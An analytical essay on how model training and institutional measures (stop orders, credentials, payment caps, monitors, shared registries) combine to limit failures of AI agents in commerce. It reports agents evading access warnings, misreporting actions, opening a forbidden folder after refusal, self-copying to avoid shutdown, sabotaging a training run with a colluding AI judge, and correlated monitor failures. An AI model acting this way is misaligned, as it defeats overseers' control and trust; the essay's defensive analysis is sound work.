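A channel for sending stop orders and training agents to obey them are complements, because each prevents more damage when the other is in place. Suppose faulty agents cause 100,000 euros of damage a month on a marketplace. If most agents ignore stop orders, the channel alone prevents only 10,000 euros of that damage. The training alone prevents none, because nobody can send an order. Together, they prevent 80,000 euros.

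Model-level and institutional measures can partly substitute for each other. Suppose an attacker adds hidden instructions to the output of a price-comparison tool in a public registry. The developer can train the model to ignore such instructions, and the registry can have publishers sign their tools, as Reid and colleagues suggest, so that agents can detect tampering. If the training alone prevents 90% of the damage, signing can prevent at most the other 10%. The substitution is only partial because signing would also expose a tampered tool that returned false prices without hidden instructions, and the training also helps against a publisher who was dishonest from the start.

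Companies make a similar choice when they deploy agents on the open internet. The more tightly a company restricts its agent, the less need there is for identity registries and reputation systems.

Whether model-level and institutional measures are complements or substitutes affects who is likely to act. If they are complements, a developer and a marketplace may each wait for the other to start, as two firms might with a warning channel that works only if both use it. If they are substitutes, each may leave the job to the other.

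### What each level needs from the other

A payment network can refuse a charge whatever the agent does, but many institutional measures rely on the agent's cooperation. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra sometimes looked for ways round access warnings. If it did the same with stop orders, a marketplace could not rely on those orders in an emergency. Credentials have a similar weakness, because an agent has to present its own and not use any others it finds. Reporting channels also work better when agents describe their actions accurately, which GPT-6.1 Astra did not always do.

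Model-level measures also depend on institutional ones. An agent that obeys every message telling it to stop is easy to sabotage, since a competitor could halt a purchasing agent an hour before a deadline. The developer can train the model to obey only signed orders to stop from someone entitled to give them, but the marketplace or a public authority has to decide who is entitled.

An agent that asks before entering another company's system needs an answer from someone with authority at that company. A marketplace could require each member to name such a person, set a time limit for replies and treat silence as a refusal.

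The number of questions agents ask also matters. If agents send a manufacturer 1,000 questions a day and each takes three minutes, answering them takes 50 staff hours a day. If a published list of what visiting agents may open settles 95% of the questions, the rest take two and a half hours. The list is an institutional measure, but it saves time only if models can apply it and recognise the cases it doesn't cover.

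### One order from start to finish

The brake order shows how the work could divide. In this version, the agent also misuses a link that the seller sends it:

1. *Training.* The developer trains the model to stay within its instructions, ask when in doubt and honour stop orders. It then tests whether the model does so.
2. *Permission.* The bicycle maker chooses the agent's tools, signs its authority to spend up to 60,000 euros and names an employee to answer its questions.
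3. *Entry.* The marketplace checks the agent's credential. Both firms have already accepted terms that define "delivery" and send disputes to arbitration in Singapore.
4. *Negotiation.* A message tells the agent to reveal the bicycle maker's maximum price, and the model ignores it. The marketplace checks whether other buyers are receiving the same message.
5. *Doubt.* The sales agent sends a link to a folder that also holds other customers' prices. The purchasing agent asks whether it may open the folder. The bicycle maker's employee can't authorise this, so the question goes to the manufacturer's named contact, who refuses.
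6. *Commitment.* The bicycle maker's harness checks the current spending limit. Both agents state the price, quantity and delivery date in a fixed format, and the payment network enforces the cap.
7. *Trouble.* The manufacturer discovers that the agent opened the folder anyway. It tells the marketplace, which suspends the agent and warns other sellers. The bicycle maker shuts the agent down and withdraws its credential.
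8. *Repair.* The two firms join their logs. An arbitrator decides who pays, and a German court enforces the decision if necessary. The developer uses the case to improve its training.

Unless the developer also hosts the model and can monitor it, the developer does most of its work before the order begins and after the order ends. The other organisations have to deal with whatever the training didn't prevent. If the model had accepted the refusal, nobody would have needed to suspend the agent or go to arbitration. If the manufacturer hadn't named a contact, even a very cautious model would have had nobody to ask.

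### Who can prevent, detect and repair each failure

Reid and colleagues sort controls by who can apply them. The same approach works for failures:

| Failure | Who can prevent it | Who can detect it | Who can repair it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An agent breaks into another company's system | Developer, deployer | Deployer, system's owner | Deployer stops the agent, owner closes the flaw |
| An agent spends more than its principal allows | Deployer | Deployer | Shared framework, through a cancellation period |
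| Two firms' agents understand "delivery" differently | Shared framework | Shared framework, through joint tests | Shared framework, through its dispute process |
| An agent gives confidential data to another company | Developer, deployer | Deployer | Nobody fully, once the other company has the data |
| Selling agents keep prices high | Shared framework, developer in part | Shared framework | Shared framework, or a public authority if the sellers broke competition law |
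| Many agents place the same order at once | Shared framework | Shared framework | Shared framework |
| Two countries give a company incompatible orders | Public authorities | Deployer | Public authorities |
| An agent copies itself and avoids shutdown | Developer, deployer | Deployer in part | Nobody yet |
| One party poses as many on the open internet | Nobody yet | Individual platforms in part | Nobody yet |
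| A failure spreads across several marketplaces | Nobody yet | Nobody yet | Nobody yet |

Developers can prevent many of these failures but can't repair most of them. Deployers can rarely undo their agents' actions outside the company without help.

Most of the gaps concern failures that spread beyond any one platform. Reid and colleagues consider Let's Encrypt, a near-universal service that issues website certificates free and automatically, the closest model for agent identity. They suggest that a standards body with government funding could set up something similar for agents, but none has done so. They also expect shared infrastructure to be much cheaper to build now than after many agents depend on incompatible systems.

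### What two layers achieve together

Suppose model-level measures fail to stop a harmful crossing in 10% of cases, and institutional measures fail in 20%. If the failures are independent, both fail in 2% of cases (20% of 10%).

In this example, institutional measures alone would stop 80 crossings in 100, but they stop only eight more once the model-level measures are in place. Two layers of protection against the same harm are therefore partly substitutes. The additional layer may still be worthwhile. If each crossing would cause 80,000 euros of damage, adding the institutional measures saves an average of 6,400 euros per case.

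*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives an example in which five independent techniques, each failing 1% of the time, all fail together only once in 10 billion cases. This result depends entirely on independence, and the paper examines whether alignment techniques really fail independently.

Suppose instead that one cause defeats both layers in 5% of cases, while their total failure rates remain 10% and 20%. In 10,000 cases:

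1. The common cause defeats both layers in 500 cases, leaving 9,500.
2. The model-level measures fail 1,000 times in total, so 500 of their failures are among the other 9,500 cases. The institutional measures fail 2,000 times in total, so 1,500 of theirs are.
3. If these remaining failures are independent, they coincide in 500 × 1,500 ÷ 9,500 cases, or about 79.
4. Both layers therefore fail in about 579 cases, or 5.8%, instead of 200.

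The common cause also changes which improvements are worth making:

| Situation | How often both layers fail |
| --- | --- |
| Independent failures | 2.0% |
| One cause defeats both layers in 5% of cases | 5.8% |
| The same, but institutional measures fail half as often overall | 5.3% |
| The common cause occurs half as often, with the layers' total failure rates unchanged | 3.8% |

Halving the institutional failure rate barely reduces the joint failure rate here, because most joint failures come from the common cause. If the failures were independent, it would halve the joint rate.

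### What could defeat both layers

*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) describes an aircraft that broke up while carrying a bomb with four safety mechanisms. The fall disengaged one mechanism, and the break-up made two others ineffective. A calculation that treated the four as independent would have greatly underestimated the chance of them failing together.

Using one model in two roles is an obvious common cause for AI agents. If the bicycle maker's agent and the marketplace's monitor run on the same model, a message that fools the agent may well fool the monitor too. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) notes that models' errors become more correlated as models become more capable, and that a model acting as a judge favours models that resemble it. It also describes a study by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus in which coding agents using 23 different models wrote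 48 programs to the same specification, and many of the programs failed in the same ways.

Buying the monitor from another developer helps less than it seems. Kim and colleagues, cited by Reid and colleagues, evaluated more than 350 language models and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

A monitor can also fail because it shares the agent's preferences. DeBardeleben describes an Anthropic simulation in which an AI research agent sabotaged a training run it opposed. An AI judge read the record but did not report the sabotage, because it shared the agent's objection.

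Other common causes have nothing to do with the model:

- An operator wrongly believes that a test network is isolated. It tells the agent so, which makes the agent less cautious, and it sees no reason to warn anyone outside.
- An attacker takes over the bicycle maker's server, changes the agent's instructions and signs orders with the company's real key. The marketplace's identity check then finds nothing wrong.

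DeBardeleben recommends that whatever proposes an action should not be its only approver. He wants reviewers to have a different task, independent information or, in some cases, a separately built system. At Los Alamos National Laboratory, where he works, a system called URSA gives several agents the same task, keeps their first attempts separate and then has them review each other's work. This can expose errors that one model would miss, although he accepts that different models can still miss the same errors.

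Simple rules may be more independent of an agent's model than a second language model would be. A payment network enforces a spending cap by comparing two numbers, so no persuasive message can change the result. A marketplace that counts orders can detect a sudden surge without interpreting what any agent wrote. These checks cover fewer kinds of misconduct, but they are unlikely to fail for the same reasons as the agent's model.

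### Institutions designed for agents

Most institutional measures so far extend existing arrangements for people and companies. In *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, Törnberg (2026) argues that agents need some institutions of their own, because human ones rely on things agents lack. For example, a person's reputation lasts for years, whereas an operator can copy or replace an agent in seconds.

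He draws seven principles from research on human institutions and applies them to science done by AI agents:

| Principle | How it could work in science | What could go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reciprocal contributions | Operators earn credits by reviewing papers and spend them to submit their own | Superficial reviews, collusion and barriers to newcomers |
| Accountable authority that others can challenge | Editors' authority depends on their performance, and authors can appeal | Established reviewers gain power, and appeals repeat their biases |
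| Separate functions | Reviewers judge whether a finding is sound separately from how important it is | The separate functions may become harder to coordinate |
| Diverse and independent judgement | Reviewers from different operators record their views before seeing anyone else's | Different models may still share errors |
| Criticism and correction | The journal rewards replications and links corrections to later work that relied on the finding | Pointless or strategic challenges |
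| Human direction | People set the goals, and agents choose how to pursue them | Agents pursue measurable progress and miss unexpected discoveries |
| Learning and adaptation | Researchers compare different rules and revise them | Agents develop informal habits that get round the rules |

Several of these principles would suit the marketplace in Singapore. It could have one body monitor agents and another decide on suspensions, and give suspended companies a quick appeal. It could also give a seller's agent better access in return for reporting attacks, but it would have to check the reports because agents might otherwise invent them.

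Under the principle of human direction, cooperation among agents is good only if it serves human goals. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents cooperated very effectively by sharing discoveries and dividing up tasks, which helped them break into Hugging Face. Törnberg therefore wants researchers to measure the capabilities of a group of agents separately from whether the group keeps to goals that people have set.

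There is little evidence so far that the principles work. Törnberg runs MoltJournal, an online journal for AI research agents, which implements the first five principles. It has machine-readable rules, holds operators accountable for their agents, and records its decisions in a public log. The journal shows that such rules can run as software, but Törnberg reports no results from it.

He proposes experiments in which similar groups of agents work under different rules. One group might have to review papers to publish, while another reviews voluntarily. Researchers could give both groups papers with known errors and count how many errors each group catches. They could also test whether the agents resist unauthorised coordination. These experiments would provide much stronger evidence than comparing human institutions, whose members and histories also differ. However, as Törnberg points out,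 an experiment can test whether agents keep to a goal but not whether the goal is legitimate.

In small simulations of related ideas, fines reduced collusion among selling agents, and agents that could vote on laws shared fish somewhat better when fish were plentiful. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists further ideas to develop, including ways for agents to make contracts and settle disputes, and institutions that would give guidance on acceptable behaviour.

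### Objections to relying on institutions

A capable, misaligned model might defeat the institutions meant to constrain it. DeBardeleben accepts that such a system could learn to manipulate its reviewers. Reid and colleagues cite research in which adding one persuasive hostile agent to a debate lowered the group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. Fines are also of little use against an agent whose goals don't depend on money or that can return under a new identity.

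Institutions can limit what an agent can reach instead of trying to change what it wants. A bank, for example, can refuse a payment regardless of the agent's goals. But an agent that can break into the bank or alter the shared log can get around these limits. Institutions therefore don't seem able to replace alignment for agents much more capable than the people and programs supervising them.

Institutions can also be slow. The Singapore Consensus warns that institutional inertia may limit new arrangements for agents, and that the companies providing agents may not agree on common standards or follow them. CLS Bank, for example, opened 28 years after Herstatt closed. However, an institution that takes years to agree on a rule may apply it in milliseconds, as a stock exchange does when it halts trading. Existing institutions can also take on new tasks, as Mastercard did when it adapted its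 network to payments by agents. The greater danger is probably that a rule will come into force after the technology has changed, so new rules should have a fixed date for review.

Shared monitoring could concentrate power in the organisation that runs it. A marketplace that reads every negotiation would learn each buyer's budget and could sell that information or use it to favour its own products. Collecting less data can reduce this danger. Reid and colleagues describe a 2025 trial by Swift, the international bank messaging network, in which 13 banks improved fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer data. Independent appeals would also help. But whoever can suspend agents still has considerable power over companies that depend on them, so a marketplace that competes with its own sellers should not make the final decision on suspensions.

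Compliance costs may favour large firms. A yearly audit that costs 200,000 euros is 0.02% of revenue for a company with sales of a billion euros, but 10% for one with sales of two million. Basing duties on what an agent is allowed to do would be better than exempting small firms, whose agents can do as much damage as those of large firms. An agent that only compares prices would then need no audit. Free shared services would also help, as Let's Encrypt did for small websites. Small firms may even gain from common rules, since they can rarely negotiate good terms with a large AI provider.

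Work on institutions may draw attention away from alignment. The two often need different people, since a payment engineer or competition lawyer would probably not otherwise be training models. But politicians' time and public money are limited, and a visible new agency might make the problem look solved.

Developers might also take less care with their models once institutional measures are in place. Suppose model-level measures fail in 10% of cases, and a new institutional layer catches 80% of the crossings that get past them. Joint failures should then fall to 2%. If the developer responds by releasing a model whose own measures fail in 25% of cases, joint failures fall only to 5%. That is still better than 10%, but more than a third of the benefit is lost. Public authorities should therefore keep testing models separately, even where the marketplace's controls work well.

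### Which level should come first

Those who would prioritise model-level measures can point to the incidents of 2026. A model that accepted refusals would not have broken into Hugging Face or the Medicare statistics portal. A model's training also still applies on the open internet, where there may be no shared institutions.

Better models can also prevent failures in systems of several agents. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Barrak in which one agent planned a task, another carried it out and a third checked the result. A flawed plan was the best predictor of failure, and later agents corrected only a small share of earlier errors.

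The case for putting institutions first rests on doubts about how much training can achieve. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) states the most sweeping position in its title. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues argue more moderately, in the theoretical companion to their market study, that trained behaviour may not hold once a capable agent faces real pressures.

In one experiment, agents trained on levels of a video game called CoinRun where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When researchers moved the coin, the agents still ran skilfully to the right and ignored it. They had learned the wrong goal, and nothing in their training would have revealed this. The companion paper therefore proposes changing the incentives and monitoring around agents so that complying is their best option, whatever goal they learned. It presents this as an addition to alignment training,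 which is sensible because an agent with an unknown goal may not respond to incentives as its designers expect.

DeBardeleben adds that alignment affects whether a model behaves well, while accountability concerns what happens when it doesn't. He notes that Anthropic reported little misaligned behaviour in its Mythos 5 model but still limited access to it because its hacking abilities could do serious damage. This is good evidence that developers don't rely on alignment alone. But many of the controls he recommends, such as narrow permissions and isolated test environments, are internal safeguards that one company can adopt by itself, so they don't show that institutions across companies should come first.

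Practical experience with groups of agents supports institutional measures more directly. Reid and colleagues cite a study in which about a third of failures came from miscoordination between agents. GitHub's engineers attributed such failures to "missing structure, not model capability". A fixed message format can prevent many of them without a better model, but firms that use the same format still have to agree on what its terms mean.

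*Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, which *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* cites, argues in its title against relying on rules alone and calls for agents that care about others. Few of these positions entirely exclude either model-level or institutional measures. The dispute is mostly about which should get additional funding and work.

Comparing the two layers numerically can help decide where to invest. If model-level measures fail in 10% of cases and institutional measures fail independently in 20%, both fail in 2%. Cutting model failures by one percentage point lowers this joint rate by 0.2 points, compared with 0.1 points for the same cut in institutional failures. Institutional work is then the better investment only if each point costs less than half as much. That may be realistic for basic measures that many organisations still lack, such as an up-to-date list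 of emergency contacts.

Whether model-level or institutional measures matter more depends on the kind of failure. When 200 agents respond to the same news by ordering too many brakes, better models prevent almost none of the harm. The model-level failure rate is close to 100%, so each percentage point cut from the institutional failure rate lowers the joint rate by nearly a full point. When an agent breaks into a server within an hour, other organisations can rarely prevent it, so better models and stronger isolation matter most. Telling the server's owner about the flaw afterwards still depends on institutions.

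A developer can change a model's instructions in a day and retrain it in weeks or months, while a shared identity system may take years to agree on and build. A government therefore has good reason to start on identity and warning channels now, even if it considers model-level work more urgent.
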